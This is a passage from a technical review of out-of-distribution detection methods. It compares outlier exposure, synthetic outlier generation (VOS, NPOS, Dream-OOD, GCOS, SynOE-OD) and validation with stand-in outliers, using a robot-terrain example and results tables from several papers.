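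WOODS outperformed the earlier methods it was compared with when the test outliers came from the same distribution as the outliers in the log. That is a reasonable test for a robot that keeps encountering the same kinds of outliers. It doesn't show how well WOODS would detect a hazard that has not yet appeared in any log, which is Alice's problem.

### Apple leaves, flowers and cars

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested these methods outside the usual benchmarks, on a classifier that labels photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a varied collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify them. For WOODS, Shah mixed these with about as many unlabelled leaf photographs. The test outliers were flowers (near) and cars and textures (far).

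| Method | Uses ImageNet-O? | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers | AUROC, cars | FPR95, cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | No | 0.415 | 100% | 0.482 | 100% |
| Energy score | No | 0.404 | 99.6% | 0.516 | 99.5% |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | No | 0.794 | 74.5% | 0.751 | 90.4% |
| WOODS | Yes, unlabelled | 0.762 | 84.7% | 0.777 | 85.8% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.826 | 84.7% | 0.873 | 55.1% |
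| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 0.952 | 21.2% | 0.938 | 30.6% |
| Extra class for outliers | Yes | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0% |

Outlier exposure doubled the AUROC on flowers, but its FPR95 was still 84.7%. Shah doesn't say which class counts as positive, so this could mean that the detector missed 84.7% of the flowers at a 5% false alarm rate, which is the usual definition, or that it had to flag 84.7% of the leaves to catch 95% of the flowers. Either way, it would be of little use in an orchard. Giving each of the five classes its own yes/no output, so that all five can be low at once, required no outliers. This method had a better FPR95 on flowers than outlier exposure, but a lower AUROC.

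The baseline AUROC of 0.415 is doubtful. Shah's text gives 0.58 for what seems to be the same measurement, which is about what the same scores would give with their order reversed. If 0.58 is correct, outlier exposure improved the AUROC much less. The low baseline also understates what the original classifier had learned. When Shah scored flowers by their distance to the nearest training leaves in the network's feature space, the AUROC was 0.81 before any exposure to outliers, nearly as high as the class probabilities achieved after it. After energy fine-tuning, the distance score's AUROC was 0.98.

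Shah treats the method that adds an extra class for outliers as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it has labelled outliers. But this method was trained on the same ImageNet-O images as outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning, which also need to know which images are outliers. The main difference is that its network started from general ImageNet weights rather than the finished leaf classifier. So the extra class, the simplest method in the comparison, was also by far the best, and it had the highest accuracy on leaves.

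This result is compatible with what Li and colleagues found with keyboards and porcupines, although it looks like the opposite. Their outlier class had two categories, while ImageNet-O has many. Apple leaves are also a narrow subject, so the network could probably learn what a leaf photograph looks like and reject everything else. The study also has gaps. Although ImageNet-O and the test sets are separate datasets, Shah doesn't describe checking ImageNet-O for flowers or cars. None of the test outliers was as similar to the ordinary data as a leaf from another fruit tree or an apple leaf with a new disease would be.

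### Training on near outliers, testing on far ones

Lunardi and colleagues separated training and test outliers more strictly in their tests on time series. They used 158 datasets, including heart recordings, gestures and engine noise, and treated each in turn as the ordinary data. Datasets with the same type of signal formed the near group, and the rest formed the far group. Each detector trained on outliers from one group and was tested on outliers from the other. Otherwise, they argue, it could memorise the signatures of the test datasets and appear to generalise.

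They report the share of outliers missed at a 5% false alarm rate, separately for recordings with one channel and with several:

| Training | One channel, near | One channel, far | Several channels, near | Several channels, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure, scored by MSP | 72.6% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| Their detector, no outliers | 12.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Their detector, with outliers | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
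| The same, with mixed-in outliers | 12.5% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

Plain outlier exposure did badly, apparently worse than no exposure. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers and scored by MSP missed 67.0% of the near outliers with one channel and 62.5% with several. The score may be much of the problem. When Lunardi and colleagues trained a network only to tell ordinary recordings from auxiliary ones and then measured distances between its features, this method missed 13% of the near outliers in both collections.

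Their own detector compares features by direction and uses the auxiliary recordings to push outliers away from ordinary data. The benefit was small in three of the four settings. In the fourth (far outliers with several channels), the auxiliary data raised the miss rate from 3.3% to 4.2%. The increase was mostly in a mixed group of less common signal types, where the miss rate rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. Blending outliers with ordinary recordings, which produces partly generated examples, lowered the overall miss rate to 3.0%.

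The near pool was also much smaller and less varied, so this experiment can't show whether nearness or lack of diversity made the near outliers poor preparation for far ones. The result should still worry Alice, because her stand-ins could differ from the lava at least as much as these two groups differ from each other.

### A better threshold result with a worse AUROC

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the auxiliary data to shape the network's features directly. Its method, RecOE, learns two small sets of directions in feature space, one that reconstructs ordinary inputs well and one that reconstructs auxiliary outliers well. RecOE treats an input as unusual if the outlier directions reconstruct it better than the ordinary ones do.

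With ImageNet-1K as the ordinary data and part of ImageNet-21K as the auxiliary data, RecOE missed an average of 36.3% of outliers at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 61.9% for standard outlier exposure. Several detectors trained without outliers also beat standard outlier exposure, including Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances and missed 49.5%. Mahalanobis++ missed slightly fewer far outliers than RecOE (27.9% compared with 31.5%) but many more near outliers (71.2% compared with 41.2%).

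In a harder experiment, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet categories as the ordinary data and 800 others as the auxiliary outliers, so both came from the same source. RecOE lowered the miss rate from 69.17% to 63.57%, but its AUROC was also lower, at 80.78% against 85.78% for standard outlier exposure. The AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so although RecOE detected more outliers at a 5% false alarm rate, it must have detected fewer at some higher rates.

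A team that can tolerate 5% false alarms should prefer RecOE here, but one that can tolerate 30% might not. Choosing by AUROC would have led the first team to the wrong detector. Still, both detectors missed more than 60% of the outliers. Shen and colleagues take the experiment as a sign that RecOE doesn't depend on a diverse auxiliary set, but 800 ImageNet categories are far more varied than anything Alice is likely to collect.

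### What it costs

Training on outliers can be difficult. Shah found that outlier exposure was unstable when trained from scratch on about 10,000 leaf images, so training had to start from an already trained classifier with a low learning rate. Putting too much weight on the outliers made the classifier unsure about leaves as well. In early WOODS runs, the loss term for unlabelled images grew until it outweighed the rest of the loss, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah's remedies included capping that growth and raising the false alarm rate permitted in training from 5% to 10%.

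The effect on accuracy varies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure raised the error on CIFAR-10 only from 5.2% to 5.3%. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without outlier exposure and found a much larger drop in accuracy. It fell on ordinary test images, and by over 10% on images of the same ten categories under changed conditions, such as blur, noise or a different source. Li and colleagues trained from scratch for 100 passes through the data, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for 10, which may explain part of the difference. In Li and colleagues' experiments, exposure improved detection on most outlier sets but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which they suggest are too unlike the natural photographs in the auxiliary data.

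That loss of accuracy matters for a robot, because changed conditions are much more common than lava. A classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions for everything unfamiliar may do worse on grass in the rain, where the robot could have carried on as usual. Alice could keep her original classifier to label the terrain and use the retrained network only to raise alarms. This would protect her accuracy but require running two networks, and the second might still stop the robot whenever it rains.

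## Generating outliers

Collecting stand-ins takes time, and Alice has to check that none of them show ordinary terrain. She could instead generate outliers from her ordinary data and train on them with outlier exposure or a similar loss. She would then set the threshold on ordinary data, as before. Generated outliers are samples from a guess about where hazards lie relative to the ordinary data, and the methods differ mainly in that guess.

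### A generator that aims for the boundary

In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) argue that outliers close to the ordinary data are the most useful for training. They show this with two classes of points in a square 100 units wide. When they scattered 100 training outliers over the whole square, the classifier stayed overconfident in empty areas near the ordinary points. When they scattered 100 outliers within the central 40 by 40 units, it was confident only about the ordinary points.

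Nobody can draw such a square around a set of photographs, so they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to find the boundary. The generator, G, takes random numbers z and returns an image. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is an ordinary one. The generator minimises

β × average of KL(uniform ‖ p(class | G(z))) + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))).

The first term is lower the closer the classifier's class probabilities are to equal. The second is low when the discriminator classifies the image as ordinary data. Ideally, the generator ends up producing images that almost pass as ordinary but fit no class. Training updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, this method raised the detection rate on photographs of scenes from 14.0% to 39.1% at a 5% false alarm rate.

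In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar and colleagues (2019) doubt that a classifier with low confidence at the boundary of its data will also have low confidence farther out. Far enough from the data, the logits of a standard network change at constant rates, and one of them nearly always rises fastest. If two classes start with equal logits and the gap grows by 0.1 with every unit of distance, it reaches 5 after 50 units, and the classifier is 99% confident. Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier on two classes of points with outliers packed closely around them, and it was highly confident about many points farther out. Giving the outliers their own class solved the problem in this experiment, though the researchers can't guarantee that it always will. The argument applies most directly to inputs that can grow without limit, and less directly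 to images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

They also found that the GAN covered only part of the boundary, even in two dimensions and after much tuning. Lee and colleagues had demonstrated their generator with a classifier that had already trained on outliers near the boundary, which nobody would have in practice.

### Sampling in feature space

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate features instead of images. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) starts from the features that a network gives its training examples. It computes the mean μ_k of each class k and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which together define a Gaussian for each class in the m-dimensional feature space. It then draws samples v from each Gaussian and keeps those whose density is below a small level ε:

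1/((2π)^(m/2) |Σ|^(1/2)) × exp(−½ (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k)) < ε.

In practice, VOS draws 10,000 samples per class and keeps the least likely one. Suppose Alice's network has two uncorrelated features, and grass has a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 4 and 1. The density is (1/8π) exp(−v₁²/32 − v₂²/2). The least likely of 10,000 samples typically lies about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, in a random direction, so it could be near (17.6, 0), (0, −4.4) or (12.4, 3.1).

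That is about 3.5 times as far from the centre as the average sample, measured in standard deviations. With 512 features, it would be only about 12% farther than average, because nearly all samples from a Gaussian with that many dimensions lie at almost the same distance from the centre. VOS's outliers are the rarest of the ordinary features that the Gaussian predicts.

The network then learns to give these outliers higher energy than ordinary features. Du and colleagues tested VOS on an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it recognises. The ordinary data had 20 kinds of object, and the outliers were other objects from a different dataset:

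| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Images from a GAN | 83.7% |
| Random noise in place of features | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real images (outlier exposure) | 90.2% |

The GAN added nothing, and plain noise produced almost half of VOS's improvement. VOS did almost as well as real outliers here, but the gap was much larger on CIFAR-10. There, VOS lowered the average miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate from 33.0% to 24.9%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure lowered it to 8.5%. The two papers' baseline figures match, so the comparison is probably fair, although the real outliers may have resembled the test scenes.

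A Gaussian describes many classes poorly. If the features of a class form a crescent, the fitted Gaussian may assign high density to the empty hollow. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) drop the Gaussian assumption in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS). Their method measures the distance from each training feature to its k-th nearest neighbour and selects the features with the largest distances as boundary points. It then makes several copies of each boundary point with random noise added and keeps the copy farthest from the training features. However, *OVOR* (2024) notes that some of these synthesized outliers can lie among the training samples.

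NPOS missed 5.8% of outliers on average and VOS missed 19.2% when the ordinary data was 100 ImageNet categories and the model was a fine-tuned CLIP. In a later comparison using a smaller network without CLIP's broad pretraining, NPOS missed 44.0% and VOS missed 49.0%, while the energy score without any outlier training missed 48.7%.

### Turning features into pictures

That later comparison comes from *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which presents Dream-OOD. The method uses labelled ordinary images and their class names to train an image network whose features line up with the vectors that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, uses for those names. It then picks boundary features and adds noise to them, much as NPOS does, and gives each result to Stable Diffusion in place of a class name. The output is 1,000 images per class, which people can look at. Too much noise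 produces far outliers that don't help the detector.

Dream-OOD missed an average of 38.8% of the outliers in that comparison, the lowest of any method. ReAct, which only clips a trained classifier's features, missed 41.2%, so Dream-OOD's 100,000 generated images reduced the average by less than three percentage points. The gain was much larger with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, where Dream-OOD missed 40.3% and the best method without generated outliers missed 65.7%. Results also varied widely between test sets. On ImageNet, NPOS missed 9% of textures and 60% of places, while Dream-OOD missed 54% of textures and 40% of places.

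Two later papers criticize where Dream-OOD places its images. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) says that Dream-OOD works for far outliers but not near ones, and instead edits ordinary photographs to change the subject while keeping the background similar. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) says that earlier methods rely on heuristics that fail to locate the boundary. Its method, NCIS, uses the diffusion model itself to compute the features and learns a more flexible description of each class.

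### Newer methods in feature space

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) controls both the direction and the distance of each outlier. The method, GCOS, finds the directions in which the features of a class vary least, usually those that account for the last 10% of the variance. It places each outlier at μ + αv, where μ is the class mean and v is one of these directions. It chooses α at random between the values at which the novelty score reaches the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores on a calibration set. This step uses a calibration set but doesn't guarantee anything about false alarms.

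In Alice's example, the second feature accounts for only 6% of the variance, so GCOS would put its outliers 2.4 to 3.0 units above or below the centre, and none to the left or right. Karzanov and Detyniecki compared the methods on four near-outlier tests and report the share of outliers missed at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Training outliers | Digits in the wrong colours | Unfamiliar dog breeds | Defective industrial parts | Other eye diseases |
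| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.5% | 80% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| VOS | 18.5% | 5% | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 25.5% | 80% | 27.7% | 89.0% |
| NCIS | 24.5% | 10% | 3.1% | 85.5% |
| GCOS | 1.0% | 0% | 23.1% | 73.0% |

VOS detected nearly all the outliers in the dog test but made detection of defective parts far worse. GCOS did better than training without outliers in all four tests, but it still missed 73% of the eye diseases, the test closest to a real hazard. The tests also seem small. The figures for industrial parts are all multiples of 1/65 and those for dogs are all multiples of 5%, so the parts test may have had as few as 65 outliers and the dog test as few as 20. Missing none of 20 outliers is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%.

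BootOOD, which Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, designed for near outliers, looks between the classes. It takes the features h_i and h_j of two ordinary images from different classes and outputs λh_i + (1 − λ)h_j, with λ chosen at random between 0 and 1. Late in training, class centres tend to be equally far from the overall centre and from one another. With C classes at distance m from the overall centre, a mixture of two class centres lies at a squared distance of

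m² [1 − 2λ(1 − λ) × C/(C − 1)].

For ten classes and λ = ½, the mixture is two thirds as far from the origin as the class centres. BootOOD trains the network to put the mixtures on shells inside the usual radius of ordinary features, in the hope that real outliers will end up there too.

The results depend on the dataset. When Wang and colleagues used feature length as the score, the AUROC was 92.4% on CIFAR-10 but 43.1% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. They used a different score for each dataset in their reported results, which have near-outlier miss rates of 31% on CIFAR-10, 51% on CIFAR-100 and 53% on ImageNet-200. Rescaling an ordinary classifier's confidence gives a miss rate of 55% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues say they chose the scores on validation data with only ordinary images, but Alice could not have learned from such data that feature length works on CIFAR-10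 and fails on CIFAR-100.

### Asking a language model what might appear

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) describes SynOE-OD, a method that adds unusual objects to street photographs. The researchers asked ChatGPT to list objects that are unusual in a street scene and got 90 classes. They used Stable Diffusion to paint objects from the list onto the road or over existing objects such as cars. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, then checked each result and drew a tight box around the new object. This produced 10,702 street scenes with 15,604 labelled outliers. The researchers trained an object detector on these scenes, with one extra class for everything unusual.

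Of 9,952 cars that Stable Diffusion was supposed to replace, 1,307 came out as cars again, and SynOE-OD restores the original picture in those cases. Without the tighter boxes, the detector's average precision on one test of real road obstacles was 1.3 instead of 46.9. Average precision runs from 0 to 100, and it rewards finding objects and placing their boxes accurately and penalises false detections.

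An ordinary object detector treats an unknown object as background, so it may not draw a box around it. On the RoadObstacle test, a detector trained without outliers found 142 of 557 obstacles. VOS found 16, since it only changes how the detector scores boxes it has already drawn. SynOE-OD found 474 but also made 471 false detections.

Twenty of ChatGPT's 90 classes also occur in the test sets. Nine are road debris, such as tyres and cardboard, and eleven are animals. Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 and trained again, then did the same with 20 classes that occur in none of the tests. They used two detectors, DINO-DETR and Grounding DINO itself:

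| Classes used in training | RoadObstacle, DINO-DETR | RoadAnomaly, DINO-DETR | LostAndFound, DINO-DETR | RoadAnomaly, Grounding DINO | LostAndFound, Grounding DINO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 90 | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| Without the 20 that overlap | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Without 20 others | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 25.1 |

Removing the overlapping classes lowered DINO-DETR's scores by at most 1.5 points, slightly more than removing the irrelevant ones did. Grounding DINO lost slightly more when the irrelevant classes were removed. LostAndFound scores varied by about a point between otherwise identical runs, so most of these differences between the two removals may be chance. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the variety of the list matters more than whether it includes the test objects. However, on LostAndFound, both shorter lists left Grounding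 DINO below the 26.4 it had scored before any training on synthetic outliers.

Adding synthetic outliers made the detector slightly worse at detecting ordinary objects but much better on RoadObstacle. Without them, DINO-DETR scored 40.4 on ordinary objects and 12.0 on RoadObstacle. With a quarter of the outlier scenes, it scored 40.0 and 46.4, and with all of them, 38.7 and 48.7. A quarter of the scenes therefore brought most of the improvement and lowered the ordinary score by only 0.4. In a separate comparison, the losses were mostly in rare classes that Stable Diffusion had painted over. The score for bicycles, which cars need to detect reliably, dropped from 35.8 to 32.3.

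Training length involves a harder trade-off. Between the first and fourth passes through the data, the score on ordinary objects rose from about 34 to 41, while the LostAndFound score fell from 36.1 to 27.5. A team that judged only by ordinary data would train for longer and not notice that it was losing much of the detection it had gained.

### What generated outliers can miss

A feature-space outlier can differ from ordinary data only in ways that the features already represent. In Li and colleagues' classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, dogs had almost the same features as cats. VOS could surround the cat features with outliers, but the dog features would still lie inside that boundary. The outliers also enter VOS's network at its last layer, so they can't train the earlier layers to distinguish the two animals. GCOS also depends on choosing the directions that matter, and it chooses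 those with the least variation. That choice is wrong if lava shifts the features in a direction where grass already varies a lot.

Generated images pass through the whole network, so training on them can teach it new distinctions, including the wrong ones. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a test in which Stable Diffusion regenerated real photographs while keeping their content. A detector of AI-generated images responded strongly long before the pictures had visibly degraded. A novelty detector trained on real ordinary images and generated outliers could learn to rely on the same traces of generation instead of on novelty. It would then score very well on other generated outliers but might miss real ones.

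SynOE-OD may even encourage the detector to rely on traces of the painting, because it restores the original car wherever the generator painted another car. The painted objects that remain are nearly all outliers, so the traces are a reliable clue. Keeping some regenerated cars, labeled "car", would make the clue less reliable. Still, the detector found 474 real obstacles that Stable Diffusion had never touched, so it can't have relied on the traces alone. A team without real outliers could at least test for this reliance by running ordinary photographs through the same generator and counting the extra alarms.

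A list of names can omit road hazards. ChatGPT's list includes a manatee, a walrus and a platypus, but no fallen tree, ladder or hole in the road. Leaving unusual objects unlabelled in the training scenes is worse than leaving them out. When Ilyas and colleagues left the 20 overlapping classes unlabelled, DINO-DETR's score on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0 to 20.0, because the model had learned to treat those objects as background.

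The usual reply is that a detector doesn't need the name of every hazard if its training outliers are varied enough. An experiment by Lee and colleagues with real images as outliers supports this. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers detected essentially all of three kinds of outlier it had never seen. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers detected 99.8% of house numbers but only about 10% of other photographs, slightly fewer than before the outlier training. But variety alone is not enough. When Du and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate outliers from the 900 ImageNet categories outside their 100 ordinary ones, the AUROC was 87.8%, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD and 90.0% for a plain classifier's confidence with no outlier training.

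The SynOE-OD test is the most direct evidence, and it supports a modest version of the reply. Its result on debris is fairly convincing, since DINO-DETR kept nearly all of its score on road obstacles when trained without the debris classes. The result on animals is weaker, because 62 of the 90 classes are animals and about 50 of those remained after the removal. Training on wolves, foxes and goats makes it much easier for a detector to find dogs and sheep. A harder test would remove every animal from the list and measure detection on the animals in RoadAnomaly.

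## Building a validation set from stand-ins

Before she settles on a detector, Alice could also compare several versions on a validation set of ordinary inputs and stand-in outliers that she holds out of training. In the street-scene experiments, longer training made detection worse, and only a test on unusual objects could reveal this.

### Three choices

Alice has to choose a detector, such as a nearest-neighbour distance or the classifier's confidence, and an alarm threshold. Most detectors also have internal settings she has to choose, such as the number of neighbours. A validation set can help her choose a good detector and good settings but still lead her to a badly wrong threshold.

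Suppose she compares detectors A and B, using snow as her stand-in. With both detectors, scores for ordinary terrain are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Snow scores average 4 with A and 3 with B, and lava scores average 1.5 with A and 1 with B, all with the same standard deviation. She picks A because it separates snow better, and it is also better on lava, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.76 for B. She then sets the threshold at 2, halfway between the means for ordinary terrain and snow. At that threshold, A falsely flags 2% of ordinary terrain and catches 98% of the snow, but only 31% of the lava.

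Alice could pick the better detector as long as A and B ranked in the same order on snow as they would on lava, but to set the threshold she needed snow and lava to have similar scores. She couldn't check this with AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score doubled, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 2 would raise false alarms on 16% of ordinary inputs.

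Researchers mostly use validation outliers to choose settings. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, tries 80 combinations of its detector's two settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation outliers from OpenOOD v1.5. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that some earlier studies tuned their detectors on the test samples themselves, which can make the results look too good. It instead uses validation outliers from categories that don't occur in the test. Both papers still start with real outliers.

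### Noise, perturbed images and hidden classes

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of stand-in that need no outside data. The simplest is an image of random noise, with each pixel drawn from a normal distribution.

The second kind is an adversarially perturbed image, an ordinary photograph in which every pixel value is raised or lowered by a small amount ε, whichever increases the classifier's error. A perturbed photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, so these images are better stand-ins for inputs that confuse the model than for new subjects.

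The third kind is a class that the classifier has never seen because the researchers hid it. This is their own method, and it works as follows:

1. Choose some classes at random and remove them from the training data.
2. Train a new copy of the classifier on the remaining classes. The hidden classes are now outliers for this copy.
3. Repeat with other random choices of hidden classes.
4. Search for the detector settings that best separate hidden classes from remaining ones, averaging the AUROC over all the copies and over several samples of images for each copy.
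5. Use those settings with the original classifier, which trained on every class.

Hidden classes come from the same source as the rest of the data, so a detector can't spot them by a difference in camera or image format. The last step assumes that settings that work for the copies also work for the original. This is less likely when many classes are hidden, but hiding only a few gives the search little variety. Alice has only three classes, so hiding one would remove a third of the classes her classifier is trained on.

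Mondal and colleagues try several numbers of hidden classes and keep the one with the highest AUROC on freshly sampled images. A higher AUROC may only mean that one group of hidden classes was easier to detect, so this comparison is shaky. On ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 categories, the reported results for four of the five detectors match those for 10 hidden classes. For three of those detectors, 10 gave the lowest average AUROC on real test outliers of the four numbers tried (tied with 20 for one of them). The loss was less than one percentage point each time, so the exact number doesn't seem to matter much.

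As written, the algorithm also draws the ordinary images for each comparison from data that the copy trained on. New ordinary images would probably look more unusual, so the hidden classes may seem easier to detect than they are.

### How much the choice of stand-in matters

Even with real outliers, the choice of tuning set matters. When Mondal and colleagues tuned several leading detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD, the miss rates varied so much that the detectors' ranking could change.

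Choosing a detector's settings using noise sometimes worked very poorly. One of their detectors, KNN, scores an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training example in feature space, and k is its only setting. With a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, KNN's AUROC on iNaturalist plants was 63.79% when they chose k using noise, 86.37% using perturbed images and 85.99% using hidden classes. With a smaller classifier, MobileNet-V2, it was 62% to 63% whichever stand-in they used.

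Their other four detectors reshape a classifier's features before computing an energy score. ReAct caps large values, and ASH removes small ones. VRA does both and also boosts the values in between. PLF replaces each value according to a function made of three straight lines. The table counts how often each kind of stand-in led to the highest AUROC over 27 combinations of classifier and test outliers:

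| Detector | Number of settings | Noise | Perturbed images | Hidden classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KNN | 1 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| ASH | 1 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| VRA | 3 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| PLF | 7 | 3 | 2 | 22 |

In the three remaining KNN comparisons, noise and perturbed images tied for first. These counts come from the published AUROCs, which don't always agree with the paper's text. For PLF with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, for example, the text reports that hidden classes gave the best result on all five test sets, but the AUROCs show this on only three.

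Hidden classes helped most with VRA and PLF, the detectors with more settings. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, tuning PLF on hidden classes instead of noise raised its AUROC on handwritten digits from 51.8%, barely better than guessing, to 78.7%. The advantage of hidden classes was often tiny with KNN. On CIFAR-10, they beat the other stand-ins on all six test sets, but by less than 0.1 percentage points each time.

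Validating with a stand-in also tends to give better results on test outliers that resemble it. PLF with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K scored 73.8% on SSB-hard, a near set, when validated with hidden classes and 64.5% when validated with noise. On textures, a far set, it scored 90.3% with hidden classes and 95.4% with noise.

Real outliers had a similar advantage on the far group. When OpenOOD tuned PLF on real photographs, PLF's AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 76.8% for near outliers and 95.3% for far ones. With hidden classes, the figures were 78.1% and 91.9%. Mondal and colleagues describe such results as generally comparable, but the share of far pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 4.7% with real photographs to 8.1% with hidden classes. The real photographs had an unfair advantage because they came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far test sets.

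The method takes a lot of computation because every choice of hidden classes requires training another classifier. The published settings require 50 classifiers for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each network design on ImageNet-1K. Mondal and colleagues say each experiment takes roughly 30 minutes on a workstation, which can hardly include training 30 ImageNet classifiers from scratch. They expect the amount of computation to be a problem for large language models and for models that label every pixel of an image. Using noise or perturbed images as stand-ins requires no retraining.

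### More settings, more ways to learn the wrong thing

With enough freedom, a detector can learn to recognise the stand-ins instead of novelty. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this by fitting detectors to real outliers and testing them in two ways. In the usual test, the detector met new images from an outlier dataset it had already been fitted to. In the stricter one, it met a dataset that had played no part in the fitting. They averaged the AUROC over 11 classifiers for ImageNet-1K and 6 for CIFAR-100:

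| What they fitted | ImageNet-1K, usual test | ImageNet-1K, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| A weight for every feature | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, giving the detector a weight for every feature raised the reported AUROC by almost 14 percentage points and lowered the AUROC on unseen datasets by 6. At a 5% false alarm rate, the same kind of detector seemed to miss 5% of outliers on ImageNet-1K but missed 35% of those from an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, the two miss rates were 26% and 80%. Validating on new images from the same outlier dataset would not have exposed the problem.

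The number of weights was not the main cause of the gap between the usual test and the unseen dataset. Lee and Kang gave a detector each image's distance to every class, either in a fixed order or sorted by size. Both versions contained the same numbers, but sorting hid which class each distance belonged to. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 16.8 percentage points with the fixed order and 6.8 with the sorted distances.

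Alice could run into the same problem. If snow resembles the target more than it resembles grass or dirt, a flexible detector may learn to flag anything close to the target. It would then catch snow reliably, including snow it had never seen, but might miss lava that looks more like dirt.

Lee and Kang could safely tune a single constant on OpenOOD's validation outliers, since it did about as well as a constant chosen on the other outlier datasets. But tuning brought almost no benefit. Compared with a score that had no constant to tune, it raised the AUROC by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet-1K and lowered it by 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

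The method in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also had only one setting to choose, the number of logits its score uses. Synthetic outliers led to nearly the same choice as real ones. But setting the number to 20% of the number of classes also worked consistently well, so a designer could choose it without any outliers.

Mondal and colleagues found that hidden classes helped most with PLF, which has seven settings. That finding need not conflict with these results, because PLF applies the same function to every feature and so can't single out the features that identify one outlier dataset. The random choice of hidden classes probably helps too, because no single group of outliers dominates the search.

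Lee and Kang used the hidden-class method to choose the constant in their own detector. On CIFAR-100, the chosen value varied by a factor of about ten between splits, and the resulting detector did worse than the score that has no constant to tune. This was only one detector on one dataset, but it suggests that averaging over many splits is necessary and may not be enough.

### Making anomalies from a few normal images

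Hiding classes requires a training set with several classes. A factory that makes one kind of cable may have only a few photographs of good cables, and it can't judge a detector by those alone. Some detectors learn to reconstruct their input and treat a large error as a sign of an anomaly. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which covers faulty sounds inside electric vehicles, notes that a low error on healthy recordings doesn't show how large the error will be on faulty ones. It therefore adds synthetic faults to the validation set. Idan (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, uses no stand-ins and judges each detector by how well it agrees with a varied group of other detectors.

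*Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (Fung, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents SWSA (Selection With Synthetic Anomalies), which needs as few as ten normal images. SWSA turns some of them into anomalies and keeps the others as normal examples. It then computes each candidate detector's AUROC on the mixture and selects the one with the highest score.

They made anomalies in two ways. CutPaste copies a patch of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. The other method uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to combine the content of one normal image with the style of another. Ten images for content and ten for style give 100 combinations. The model was already trained on ImageNet and needed no further training. Its images have realistic textures and backgrounds, but the objects in them are often distorted.

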